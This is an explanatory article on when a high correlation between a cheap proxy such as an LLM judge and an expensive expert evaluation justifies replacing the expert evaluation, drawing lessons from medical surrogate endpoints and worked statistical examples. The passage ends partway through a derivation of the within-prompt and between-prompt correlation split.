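# When a high correlation with a gold standard justifies replacing an expensive evaluation

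## What it means to replace a costly evaluation with a cheap one

An evaluation measures how well an AI system does a task. A program can run some evaluations alone, such as multiple-choice tests. Others need people: experts who read and rate the answers, customers who talk to the system, or professionals who are timed on the same tasks. People are slow and expensive, so researchers often replace them with something cheaper, usually another language model, and defend this by citing a high correlation between its scores and the human ones.

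The gold standard is the costly evaluation whose result we want, and the proxy is the cheap evaluation proposed to replace it. Suppose ten language models each answer the same 200 medical questions. Each of the 2,000 answers is an item, the unit that receives a score. Doctors rate every answer from 0 to 100, and a model's gold score is the average rating of its 200 answers. Another language model, called an LLM (large language model) judge, then rates the same answers under the same instructions at a small fraction of the price. The ten models and their answers make up the checking set, the models and items used to compare the proxy with the gold standard. The judge's ten averages have a correlation of 0.95 with the doctors' ten averages, so when an eleventh model appears, the team running the evaluation reports only the judge's score. Whether the 0.95 correlation justifies this depends in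 part on what a correlation measures.

### Measures of agreement

Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. With x for a model's proxy score, y for its gold score, and x̄ and ȳ for the averages over all models, the formula is:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The result lies between −1 and 1. Spearman's coefficient is the same calculation applied to ranks (1 for the lowest score, 2 for the next, and so on) instead of scores. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of models that the proxy and gold standard put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Mean absolute error is the average distance, in points, between the proxy score and the gold score, regardless of which is higher.

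The table gives invented scores for five models from experts and from three LLM judges.

| | Gold score | Judge P | Judge Q | Judge R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Model B | 50 | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Model C | 60 | 80 | 70 | 65 |
| Model D | 70 | 90 | 60 | 75 |
| Model E | 80 | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Pearson's r | | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Spearman | | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Kendall's tau | | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
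| Mean absolute error | | 20 | 4 | 8 |

Judge P scores every model 20 points too high. Its average is also 20 points too high, so the distances from the average (−20, −10, 0, 10 and 20) are the same as in the gold column, and r is 1,000/1,000, or 1. All three coefficients are perfect even though all five scores are wrong. Doubling or halving every score would also leave r at 1, because r doesn't depend on the level or scale of the scores.

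Judge Q scores three models exactly right but swaps the scores of C and D. Its r falls to 900/1,000, or 0.9, and its tau to (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8, because one of the ten pairs is in the wrong order. Even so, its scores are five times closer to the experts' than judge P's are. Judge R puts the models in the right order but spaces them wrongly, with model A far below the rest. Its r is 1,350/1,500, also 0.9, while both rank coefficients stay at 1. A reader therefore cannot tell from an r of 0.9 whether the models are in the correct order.

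The proxy bias for a model is its average proxy score minus its average gold score. Judge P has a bias of +20 for every model. Judge Q has a bias of +10 for C, −10 for D and zero for the others. Bias distorts comparisons when it differs between models, as Judge Q's does.

Many evaluations produce verdicts instead of scores, such as pass or fail. Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It flatters raters who pass nearly everything, because they will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

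kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate at which two evaluations would agree if each kept its pass rate but their verdicts were independent. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, used an LLM judge to screen out careless participants and compared its verdicts with one author's on 51 sessions. Both passed 34 sessions and both failed 9, so they agreed on 84%. But the judge passed 36 sessions and the author 40, and at those pass rates chance agreement is 62%. Kappa is (0.843 − 0.617)/(1 − 0.617), or about 0.59.

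A researcher can apply such measures to each model's average score, which gives a model-level correlation, or to the scores of single answers, which gives item-level agreement. The 0.95 in the medical example is a model-level correlation based on ten pairs of averages, regardless of how many answers went into them.

### Judges, simulated users and estimated baselines

LLM judges are the most familiar proxy. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) called human evaluation the gold standard for human preferences, described it as "exceptionally slow and costly", and proposed GPT-4 as a substitute. Such a judge can pick the better of two answers, score a single answer, or grade an answer against a reference solution. Their main test used answers from six models to 80 two-part questions. Some 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about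 3,000 votes on which answers were better, and GPT-4 agreed with 85% of those votes, excluding ties.

Other systems work through conversation, and the proxy replaces the person they talk to. *τ-bench* (2024) tests customer-service agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools as well as talk. A language model plays the customer from written instructions, for instance to exchange a keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches. The agent asks questions, looks up the order, follows the shop's policy and changes a database. According to *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a run succeeds if the database ends in the one correct state and the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed. A program can check both, so the customer is the only human role left to replace. The gold standard uses the same agent, tasks and scoring rule but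 has a real person play the customer, as Zhou and colleagues did with 451 people on all 165 tasks. Models do more in later simulations. In τ²-bench, according to the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), the simulated user can also operate tools and change the environment, and in a synthetic environment a model produces the tasks or the software world itself.

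A proxy can also replace the human baseline, the record of how people do on the same tasks, which is needed to express a model's ability in human terms. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the research organisation METR timed people with relevant expertise and used their times to derive each model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The cheaper alternative is to estimate the human times. *WeirdML Time Horizons* used a language model's estimates of how long a median AI researcher would need without AI help. *AlphaEval* (2026) also started from AI estimates of human hours, but practitioners in each field reviewed and corrected them.

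### What the gold standard costs

Expert pay varies widely by field and country. For *LexPilot* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of legal advice, two reviewers with master's degrees in law earned $15 an hour and each spent 15 hours checking 800 consultations, for a total of $450. *Metric Match* (2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for oncologists, on tasks that can take several hours each. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) paid 38 experts $48,700 to annotate and clean its data. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives a rough cost per thousand items of $1,000 or more for human evaluation and $10 to $50 for an LLM judge.

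Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research institute RAND, costed people and a model on the same work. Administrative assistants took about five hours to grade 47 school essays at $60 an hour, or $300 a batch. GPT-4.1 graded a batch of that size for about $0.19 in 10 seconds. For a 48-item biology test the figures were $240 and four hours against $0.16 and 16 seconds. At the essay rates, the 2,000 medical answers would cost about $12,800 to grade by hand and about $8 by model. Cheaper labour narrows the gap without closing it: at the $16 an hour that the report gives for crowd workers, the essays would cost about $80, still some 420 times the price of the model. (The report prints 726 times, which does not follow from its own figures.)

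Those graders, however, were themselves a cheaper substitute for experts, whose grades were the standard for both the graders and the model. Dev and colleagues also assume that the expert grades already exist. Where they do not, somebody has to pay experts to grade a checking set before anyone can know how good the cheap grader is, and in a new field that may be the largest expense.

Trials with real users take more time than you would expect from their budgets. *CentaurEval* (2025), a study of people programming with AI help, paid 45 expert participants about $40 each, roughly $1,800, plus $480 for software accounts. Seshadri and colleagues recruited about 40 people in each of nine groups (22 in one of them), and each person was to hold four conversations in 35 to 40 minutes. That is around 200 hours of participants' time to test one agent on 18 tasks. Testing a second agent would require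 new conversations, because a transcript with one agent doesn't show how the customer would have replied to another.

Building realistic tasks is expensive too. *AgentSynth* (2025) estimates that the 175 tasks in TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of simulated office work, took about 17 hours of labour each to build, which would cost $34 to $425 per task at wages of $2 to $25 an hour. AgentSynth's automatic method produces a task with a recorded solution for about $0.60.

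The main expense of human baselines is skilled working time. METR's time-horizon study used more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, recruited 24 researchers and paid each of them for 4 to 16 hours of preparatory reading; at least two people then attempted every task. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of professional work such as banking and law, had experts carry out only a fifth of its tasks from scratch. These 96 tasks took 1.37 hours on average, or about 130 hours in total. Unlike a rating or a conversation, a baseline remains valid for every later model that attempts the same task, but it stops being useful once the tasks are too easy for the models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even its enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated and called for longer ones, which require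 more paid hours for every human attempt.

### The usual argument for replacement

Given savings this large, a researcher needs only a reason to believe the cheap scores, and correlation with the expensive ones provides it. This is an appeal to convergent validity, the idea in measurement theory that a new measure is sound if it correlates with an established measure of the same thing. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, found that early studies of LLM judges relied mainly on convergent validity, usually measured with Pearson's, Spearman's or Kendall's coefficient. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) criticises the common procedure, in which experts rate a convenience sample, the researchers compute a measure of agreement, and if it passes some threshold they rely on the LLM's ratings from then on.

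The checks used to justify replacing human annotators with an LLM judge are often small. For *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report on a European language model, a human annotator marked 1,200 answers, 100 from each of three models on each of four tests. The developers used Pearson correlations with those marks to justify an LLM judge. The judge's task was easy, since the annotator only had to say whether an answer matched a known solution. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), a study of the inner workings of language models, had three people label 50 instances for each of two tasks, and concluded from a statistical test that LLM judges "can reliably substitute for human annotation" in comparisons of that kind. Both checks concern narrow tasks, and neither shows that the same judge would be adequate for harder ones.

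Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. On the checking set, the proxy correlates highly with the gold standard.
2. The correlation reflects the quality that the evaluation is meant to measure.
3. The correlation will hold for the models and the decision at hand.
4. Therefore the proxy may replace the gold standard.

Researchers usually report evidence for premise 1 and leave the other two unstated. Premise 2 would fail if, for example, doctors and the judge both favoured long answers, because their scores would then rise together for a reason unrelated to medicine. Premise 3 is a prediction, and agreement can vary widely between similar uses. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and LLMs ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of that skill. These figures are weighted kappas, which count near misses on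 a scale as partial agreement.

Each premise needs its own test because each can fail while the others hold. The first step is to identify the decision, because it determines which errors matter. For example, judge P satisfies premise 1 perfectly and is safe to use for ranking the five models, but anyone using it to find out whether model B scores above 60 would get the wrong answer.

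## What a proxy must get right for each kind of decision

People use evaluations for at least five purposes: to rank many models, to choose between two close ones, to test whether a score crosses a threshold, to act on a single item, and to track change over time. A different kind of error in the proxy can lead to the wrong decision in each case.

### Five uses of an evaluation

A leaderboard ranks many models, so a uniform bias like judge P's doesn't affect the order. The proxy puts two models in the wrong order when its bias favours the weaker one by more than the gap between them. Kendall's tau measures how often this happens. Ten models make 45 pairs, and a tau of 0.82 means four of them are in the wrong order. Tau counts every pair equally, so someone who only wants to know which model is best should also check the pairs near the top.

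Often a team has just two candidates, such as the current version of a support chatbot and a revised one, and the gap between them is small. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), a paper from Spotify, works through such a case. The old version actually answers 63% of requests well and the new version 65%. The judge passes 90% of the old version's good answers and 5% of its bad ones, for a pass rate of 58.55%. Because the new version's style suits the judge slightly less, it passes only 87% of that version's good answers and again 5% of the bad ones, for a pass rate of 58.30%. The judge therefore shows a loss of 0.25 points when the true change is a gain of 2. Testing on more questions would make the judge's result more precise but would not correct it. To find out whether a judge can settle close cases, the team needs earlier pairs of similar versions, with the judge's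 difference and the gold difference for each pair. The typical error in the judge's difference must be well below the gap the team wants to detect.

When a decision depends on a threshold, a proxy must get the level of the scores right as well as their order. Suppose a developer releases a model only if it gives dangerous help in response to no more than 5% of harmful requests. Experts who read the answers find rates of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10% for five models. An LLM judge recognises half of the dangerous answers and never flags a safe one, so it reports 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5%. Pearson's r, Spearman's coefficient and Kendall's tau are all 1, but all five models pass, including three whose true rates exceed the 5% limit. The proxy bias of the models near the threshold would have revealed the error, since it is −2 points at a true rate of 4% and −3 points at 6%.

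In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) also separate ranking from estimating levels. They compared five language model configurations on 4,961 prompts, using GPT-5 as the expensive judge that supplied gold scores. The 95% confidence intervals they calculated from a cheap judge's raw scores missed the true average in all 50 repetitions. These intervals account only for sampling error, so with thousands of prompts they are narrow and centered on a biased value.

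Some decisions concern a single item, such as whether to show one answer to one patient. Averages are little help here because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose that 50 of 100 answers are good, and that a judge rejects ten good ones and passes ten bad ones. It still passes 50 answers, so its bias is zero, but 20 of its decisions are wrong. Measures of item-level agreement reflect these errors. The judge agrees with the experts on 80% of answers, and kappa is 0.6. It also helps to count wrong passes and wrong rejections separately, since a bad answer that reaches a patient may do far more harm than a good one that is withheld. A system that generates several answers to a prompt and keeps the best (best-of-n selection) depends more narrowly on how well the judge's scores correlate with the experts' scores among answers to the same prompt.

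A proxy used to track change over time needs a bias that stays constant. If a product's judge score rises from 70 to 74 in a year while experts would have given it 68 on both dates, the bias has grown from 2 points to 6 and the product hasn't improved. The cause may be an update to the judge, or a new style of answer that the judge overrates. A team can detect this by having experts rate a fresh sample at each date. Schultzberg points out that teams tend to lose this information once they rely on the proxy, because if they release every change that gets a high judge score without testing it on users, they never learn how those changes turned out. Schultzberg proposes testing a random share of them anyway.

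### How medicine learned to distrust correlated surrogates

Medical researchers faced the same problem decades earlier. The outcome that matters in a drug trial, such as death, is often rare or slow to occur, so they measure a surrogate endpoint such as blood pressure. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, quotes a definition from that period that required a surrogate to be "sufficiently well correlated" with the true endpoint to justify the substitution.

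The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested a surrogate of this sort. Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, and certain drugs suppress those beats. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), doctors tried the drugs on 2,309 patients, then randomly assigned an active drug or a placebo to the 1,727 whose extra beats had responded. Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on the drugs encainide and flecainide died (7.7%), against 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). There were 33 deaths from arrhythmia or nonfatal cardiac arrests on the drugs and 9 on placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

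Extra heartbeats did correlate with death, and a drug had suppressed them in every patient in the comparison. Yet the two drugs more than doubled the death rate.

A few months before the CAST report, Prentice had proposed a stricter standard. A surrogate is valid if a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, list four criteria for checking this:

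1. The treatment affects the surrogate.
2. The treatment affects the true endpoint.
3. The surrogate is associated with the true endpoint.
4. Among patients with the same surrogate value, the treatment makes no further difference to the true endpoint.

The last of these is the Prentice criterion, f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S), where S is the surrogate, T is the true endpoint and Z is the treatment. A correlation is evidence only that the surrogate and the true endpoint are associated, which Buyse and colleagues expect of any sensible surrogate. The CAST drugs must have violated the Prentice criterion, because if they had affected survival only through the extra beats, fewer extra beats would have meant fewer deaths.

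The Prentice criterion is hard to confirm, because a trial that detects no treatment effect beyond what the surrogate explains may have been too small. A surrogate can also be valid for some treatments and not for others. In Prentice's example, blood pressure may be a fair surrogate for heart disease in trials comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but is unlikely to be one in trials comparing drugs that lower cholesterol.

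In 1996 the statisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets reviewed cases in which surrogates had misled researchers, and summed up the lesson as "a correlate does not a surrogate make". They required that the effect of a treatment on the surrogate predict its effect on the true endpoint. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (Baker and Kramer, 2003) showed that even a perfect correlation within each group of patients is not enough. The same argument applies to language models. Suppose the doctors' scores equal the judge's on every answer from the old model, but are 80% of the judge's on every answer from the new one. The correlation within each model is exactly 1. If the judge's averages are 70 for the old model and 80 for the new one, the doctors' averages are 70 and 64, so the judge ranks the worse model higher.

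Statisticians call the medical version of this reversal the surrogate paradox. A treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) gives an example in which a hidden factor influences both the surrogate and the outcome. The treatment raises the chance of a good surrogate result by 62 percentage points, and a good surrogate result raises the chance of a good outcome by 30 points. Multiplying the two gives a predicted gain of about 19 points, but the treatment actually lowers the chance of a good outcome by 5 points.

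*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Higher surrogate values must go with better outcomes, the treatment must not lower the surrogate anywhere in its range, and patients with the same surrogate value must do at least as well with the treatment as without it. The third condition is a one-sided version of the Prentice criterion that allows the treatment to have extra benefits the surrogate doesn't capture, but no extra harms.

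### The two-level test

Buyse and Molenberghs extended Prentice's work in *Criteria for the validation of surrogate endpoints in randomized experiments* (1998), and in 2000 they and their colleagues turned it into a test that uses many trials at once. Researchers estimate the treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the true endpoint in each trial, then calculate two measures. Individual-level association is the correlation between surrogate and true endpoint across patients, after removing the effects of treatment and trial. Trial-level association is the R² between the two sets of treatment effects, or the share of variation in effects on the true endpoint that effects on the surrogate can predict.

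Individual-level and trial-level associations can differ greatly. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes 12 breast cancer trials with 11,955 patients, where the surrogate was the disappearance of the tumour by the time of surgery. Patients whose tumours disappeared had less than half the rate of later relapse or death, which is a strong individual-level association. At the trial level, however, R² was 0.03, so a treatment's effect on tumour disappearance barely predicted its effect on relapse or death.

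Confounding partly explains this. Patients with milder disease tend to do well on both the surrogate and survival, whichever treatment they receive, which produces a correlation across patients even if the treatment's effect on the surrogate is unrelated to its effect on survival. Doctors may also treat a patient more aggressively after a poor surrogate result, which narrows the difference in survival.

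Other surrogates pass at both levels. In eight trials of treatment after surgery for another group of breast cancer patients, survival without relapse had a correlation of 0.90 with overall survival across patients and an R² of 0.85 across trials. Using it, researchers could analyse a trial after about 6 years instead of 13. However, the relationship between a surrogate and survival can weaken over time. In advanced colorectal cancer, the R² between effects on tumour progression and effects on survival was 0.98 in an early set of 10 trials and 0.46 in a later set of 22. By then, patients had better treatments available after their cancer progressed.

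Regulators have not always applied these lessons. *Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) cites a review of 194 American cancer drug authorisations that relied on surrogates, 61% of which had no documented correlation between the surrogate and mortality. Germany's health technology institute, by contrast, considers a validation highly reliable only if the lower end of the correlation's 95% confidence interval is at least 0.85, so an estimate of 0.95 could still fail if it came from too few trials.

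### From patients and trials to items and models

The table shows how the medical terms correspond to those of AI evaluation.

| Clinical trials | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Patient | Item |
| Treatment and control | New model and old model |
| True endpoint | Gold score |
| Surrogate endpoint | Proxy score |
| Trial | Comparison of two models on a set of items |
| Treatment effect | Difference between the models' average scores |
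| Individual-level association | Item-level agreement within each model |
| Trial-level association | R² between proxy differences and gold differences over many comparisons |

With this translation, a team can check the Prentice criterion. Among all the answers that the judge scored 80, for example, the doctors' average score should be the same whichever model wrote them. Landesberg and Narayan ran a related check on average scores. They used one configuration to learn how to convert judge scores into gold scores. The conversion held for three other configurations but failed for a deliberately unhelpful one.

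Question difficulty plays the same role here as disease severity. Doctors and the judge both give high scores to answers to easy questions and low scores to answers to hard ones, so item-level agreement can be high even when the judge can't tell a better model from a worse one.

A model-level correlation, such as the 0.95 in the medical example, is closer to the trial-level measure because it compares averages. But it usually comes from models that differ widely, and the next decision may be about a small revision of one model. Schultzberg warns against mixing unlike comparisons. In a constructed example, differences in judge scores predict nothing within either of two classes of change, but the R² for both classes together is 0.81 because one class does better than the other on both measures.

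Even a strong trial-level association leaves many decisions open. Schultzberg models a team that uses the judge's score alone to release a change when the risk that it brings no benefit is at most 10%, and to drop a change when the chance that it would help is at most 10%. With an R² of 0.9 (a correlation of 0.95), the team can settle 43% of changes this way and must test the other 57% on users. With an R² of 0.6, it can settle about 20%. These figures assume normally distributed effects and a particular amount of noise in the judge's scores, so they would differ for other teams.

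The paper also tries the method on 183 headline changes from the news site Upworthy. A judge rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the true endpoint was the click rate. R² was only 0.023, although both measurements were fairly precise, and the method sent every change to a user test. The weak result is unsurprising because a clear headline isn't necessarily a tempting one. Premise 2 fails here because the judge measured a quality other than the one that mattered.

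The analogy with medicine fails in several ways. A good surrogate ideally lies on the causal path from treatment to outcome, as blood pressure may lie on the path from a drug to fewer strokes. A judge's score is not on such a path, and Landesberg and Narayan treat it and the gold score as two measurements of the same answer. A biological argument for trusting a surrogate therefore has no direct counterpart here.

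In most clinical trials, each patient receives only one of the treatments, so nobody can observe what the other would have done. AI evaluation is easier in this respect because two models can answer the same question. Experts can also rate both answers within minutes instead of waiting years for a result. These advantages shrink when the gold standard is the behaviour of real users. As Schultzberg notes, the judge then scores answers while the outcome is measured for users, so there may be no common unit for calculating an individual-level association.

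### When a weaker proxy is the better choice

Drug regulators continued to use surrogates despite CAST. In 1992, in response to the AIDS epidemic, the US Food and Drug Administration began to approve drugs for serious illnesses on surrogate evidence. Buyse and colleagues note in their 2022 review that the agency still requires evidence of long-term benefit before it fully approves breast cancer drugs. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) proposes similar stages for medical language models. Evaluators can use a cheap measure for early decisions, where mistakes are easy to reverse, and the expensive one to confirm the few decisions that matter most.

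For a given budget, a cheap measure can be more accurate than an expensive one because it allows far more measurements. Suppose a team must choose between two medical models, and the better one leads by 2 points on the doctors' scale. As in the earlier example, a doctor's rating costs $6.40 and a judge's rating costs $0.004. The difference between the two models' scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 20 points. The judge adds noise to this difference with a standard deviation of 30 points, so on single questions its differences correlate with the doctors' at only 0.55.

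For $1,280, the doctors can rate both models' answers to 100 questions. Their estimate of the gap between the models has a standard error of 20/√100, or 2 points. For $20, the judge can rate both answers to 2,500 questions, with a standard error of √(20² + 30²)/√2,500, or about 0.72 points. The remaining risk is that the judge's bias differs between the two models.

| Measure | Cost | Judge's bias against the better model | Chance of choosing the better model |
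|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, 100 questions | $1,280 | | 84% |
| Judge, 2,500 questions | $20 | 0 points | 99.7% |
| Judge, 2,500 questions | $20 | 1 point | 92% |
| Judge, 2,500 questions | $20 | 1.5 points | 76% |
| Judge, 2,500 questions | $20 | 3 points | 8% |

The judge is more likely than the doctors to pick the better model as long as its bias against that model is below about 1.3 points. With a bias of 1.5 points, it picks the wrong model 24% of the time, compared with 16% for the doctors, but it saves $1,260, so it is still cheaper overall unless a mistake costs more than about $15,000. A mistake probably costs much less than that if the team is choosing between two prompts and can reverse the choice next week, but it could cost far more if the team is releasing a medical product.

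The team doesn't know the bias, and measuring it is expensive. Comparing the judge with the doctors on 100 questions would give the difference in bias with a standard error of 3 points, which is too large to rule out the worst case in the table. Reducing that error to 0.65 points would take about 2,100 questions and $27,000 of doctors' ratings. The doctors could match the judge's precision without the judge by rating answers to about 770 questions, for $9,800. A full check of the judge is therefore not worth the money for a single decision. It is worth the money when the result will hold for many later comparisons of the same kind. Statistical methods that combine a few gold labels with many cheap scores can reduce the cost further.

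## Agreement on rankings and agreement on single items

The $20 judge in the last example was unreliable on any single question, but when it was unbiased, it nearly always picked the better medical model because most of its errors cancelled out over 2,500 questions. A judge can therefore rank models well while scoring single answers badly. A judge's scores can also match the experts' across thousands of answers even though it can't identify the better of two answers to the same question.

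### Why averaging raises a correlation

Suppose a judge scores N answers from each of many models. Each score is the sum of three parts:

proxy score = model's true score + proxy bias for that model + item noise

A model's true score is the average gold score it would get on an unlimited number of questions. The bias is the same for every answer from a given model. Item noise varies from answer to answer around an average of zero. It includes the judge's random errors and real differences in quality between one model's answers. Across models, true scores have a standard deviation of T and biases have a standard deviation of B. Item noise has a standard deviation of S.

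Averaging over N answers leaves the true score and the bias unchanged but divides the variance of the noise by N. If the three parts are independent, the variance of the mean proxy score across models is T² + B² + S²/N. Its covariance with the true score is T², because the true score is the only part the two have in common. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

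r = T² / [T × √(T² + B² + S²/N)] = T / √(T² + B² + S²/N)

The table uses T = 10, B = 3 and S = 40, and compares this judge with one that has no bias.

| Answers per model (N) | Correlation with B = 3 | Correlation with B = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Unlimited | 0.958 | 1 |

The judge is no better in the last row than in the first. With one answer per model, the noise is so large that the bias makes no visible difference. At about 180 answers, noise and bias contribute equally to the error, and beyond that bias contributes more. No number of answers can raise the correlation above 10/√109, or about 0.958. T is smaller for closely matched models, so this ceiling is lower for them.

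If all the models answer the same questions, a hard question lowers every model's score. To the extent that it lowers them equally, it doesn't affect the comparison, and S covers only the remaining noise.

The 0.24 in the first row is the correlation between one judge score and the model's true score. Item-level agreement is the correlation between that judge score and the experts' score for the same answer. It can be much higher, depending on how much of the noise comes from real differences in quality between a model's answers. If all the noise is judge error, the item-level correlation is also 0.24. If real quality varies between a model's answers with a standard deviation of 20 points, it is √(500/1,709), or 0.54. If all the noise is real variation, it is above 0.99. The model-level correlation over 1,000 answers is about 0.95 in all three cases, so it is almost useless for estimating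 agreement on single answers.

### Rankings from judges that often disagree with people

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested how this works with recent judges. They took 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and asked five LLM judges to choose between the same answers. The comparisons covered nine models, or 36 pairs.

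| Judge | Kappa with users' votes | Kendall's tau with users' ranking | Pairs in the wrong order, of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

All five judges have a low kappa, partly because each vote reflects the taste of one user. Two of them still rank the models almost as users do. Han and Kim preregistered the prediction that the median kappa would be below 0.6 and the median tau above 0.8. They were right about kappa, but the median tau was only 0.67. A judge with poor item-level agreement can therefore rank models well, but not every such judge does.

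Han and Kim also tested whether more verdicts would help, using 23 pairs of models on which users had a clear favourite. They drew repeated random samples of 25, 50 and 100 comparisons from each pair and looked for the smallest sample size that picked the users' favourite at least 95% of the time. Flash-Lite and Haiku needed only 25 verdicts on 22 of the pairs. The users' own votes needed 50 or more on eight pairs, so these two judges were less noisy than individual users. Sonnet failed to reach 95% at any sample size on 6 pairs, Opus on 8 and Luna on 16. On some of those pairs the judge picks the two models almost equally often, and a much larger sample might be enough. On others it picks the wrong model more often, so more verdicts wouldn't help.

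These figures measure how closely verdicts match the preferences of Arena users. Han and Kim point out that the figures don't show that Haiku's verdicts are more correct than those of Opus, a larger model from the same company.

A more extreme case comes from research on search engines, where researchers compare systems using assessors' labels of which documents are relevant to each query. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) includes a deliberately naive baseline that starts with 256 human judgments and labels every remaining document irrelevant. Its agreement with human labels was worse than chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.34 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Its ranking of search systems still had a Spearman correlation of 0.70 with the ranking from human labels, though the 256 human judgments probably account for much of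 that correlation. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) reports a similar gap for a simple rule that labels a passage by its similarity to the query. On two test collections, the rule's alpha was low, but Kendall's tau for its ranking of systems was above 0.85.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared human and LLM ratings of five traits of chatbot behaviour. Twenty-five models each answered 20 everyday prompts five times, giving 2,500 responses. Three LLM judges together rated all the responses, but no judge rated models from its own developer. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the responses, about 12 per model. The table gives item-level agreement as an intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement.

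| Trait | Item-level agreement | Model-level correlation, same 300 responses | Model-level correlation, judges' ratings of all 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness (caution, refusals) | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Verbosity | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Responsiveness | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Boldness | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Deference | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

Pearson's r on single responses ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness, and the model-level correlation was higher for both traits. The difference varied by trait. People and judges agreed far less about the boldness of single responses than about their verbosity, yet the model-level correlations for the two traits were nearly the same.

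A bias that averaging can't remove probably limited the judges' agreement with people on verbosity. Across models, the judges' verbosity ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with the number of words per response, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. If a model usually writes long answers, judges that equate length with verbosity will overrate its verbosity on nearly every response. But the evidence is weak because it covers only 25 models, and the 95% confidence interval for verbosity in the last column runs from 0.11 to 0.82.

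Two features of the 300 responses raise the figures in the middle column. People and judges rated the same responses, so an unusually cautious answer moved both averages in the same direction. Contreras also chose the subset to cover the full range of the judges' scores, which widens the differences between responses.

### When hard prompts inflate a correlation

Averages can hide disagreement about single answers, and a correlation across single answers can also mislead. In this invented example, doctors and a judge score two models' answers to an easy question and a hard one.

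| Answer | Doctors | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question, model A | 90 | 80 |
| Easy question, model B | 80 | 90 |
| Hard question, model A | 40 | 30 |
| Hard question, model B | 30 | 40 |

Pearson's r over the four answers is 2,400/2,600, or 0.92. Yet on both questions, the judge gives the worse answer the higher score. It also ranks model B above model A, with averages of 65 and 55, while the doctors' averages are 55 for B and 65 for A. The correlation is high only because both models did well on the easy question and badly on the hard one.

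Splitting the covariance into two parts exposes the problem:

total covariance = covariance of the prompt averages + average covariance within prompts

The doctors' scores and the judge's scores both average 85 on the easy question and 35 on the hard one, so the covariance of the question averages is 25 × 25, or 625. Within each question, the doctors score one answer 5 points above their average and the judge scores it 5 points below its own, and they do the reverse for the other answer. The covariance within questions is therefore −25, and the total covariance is 600.

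The same split applies to the correlation. Let p be the share of the judge's variance that lies between prompts, and q the same share for the gold scores. Then:

overall r = between-prompt r × √(p × q) + within-prompt r × √[(1 − p) × (1 − q)]

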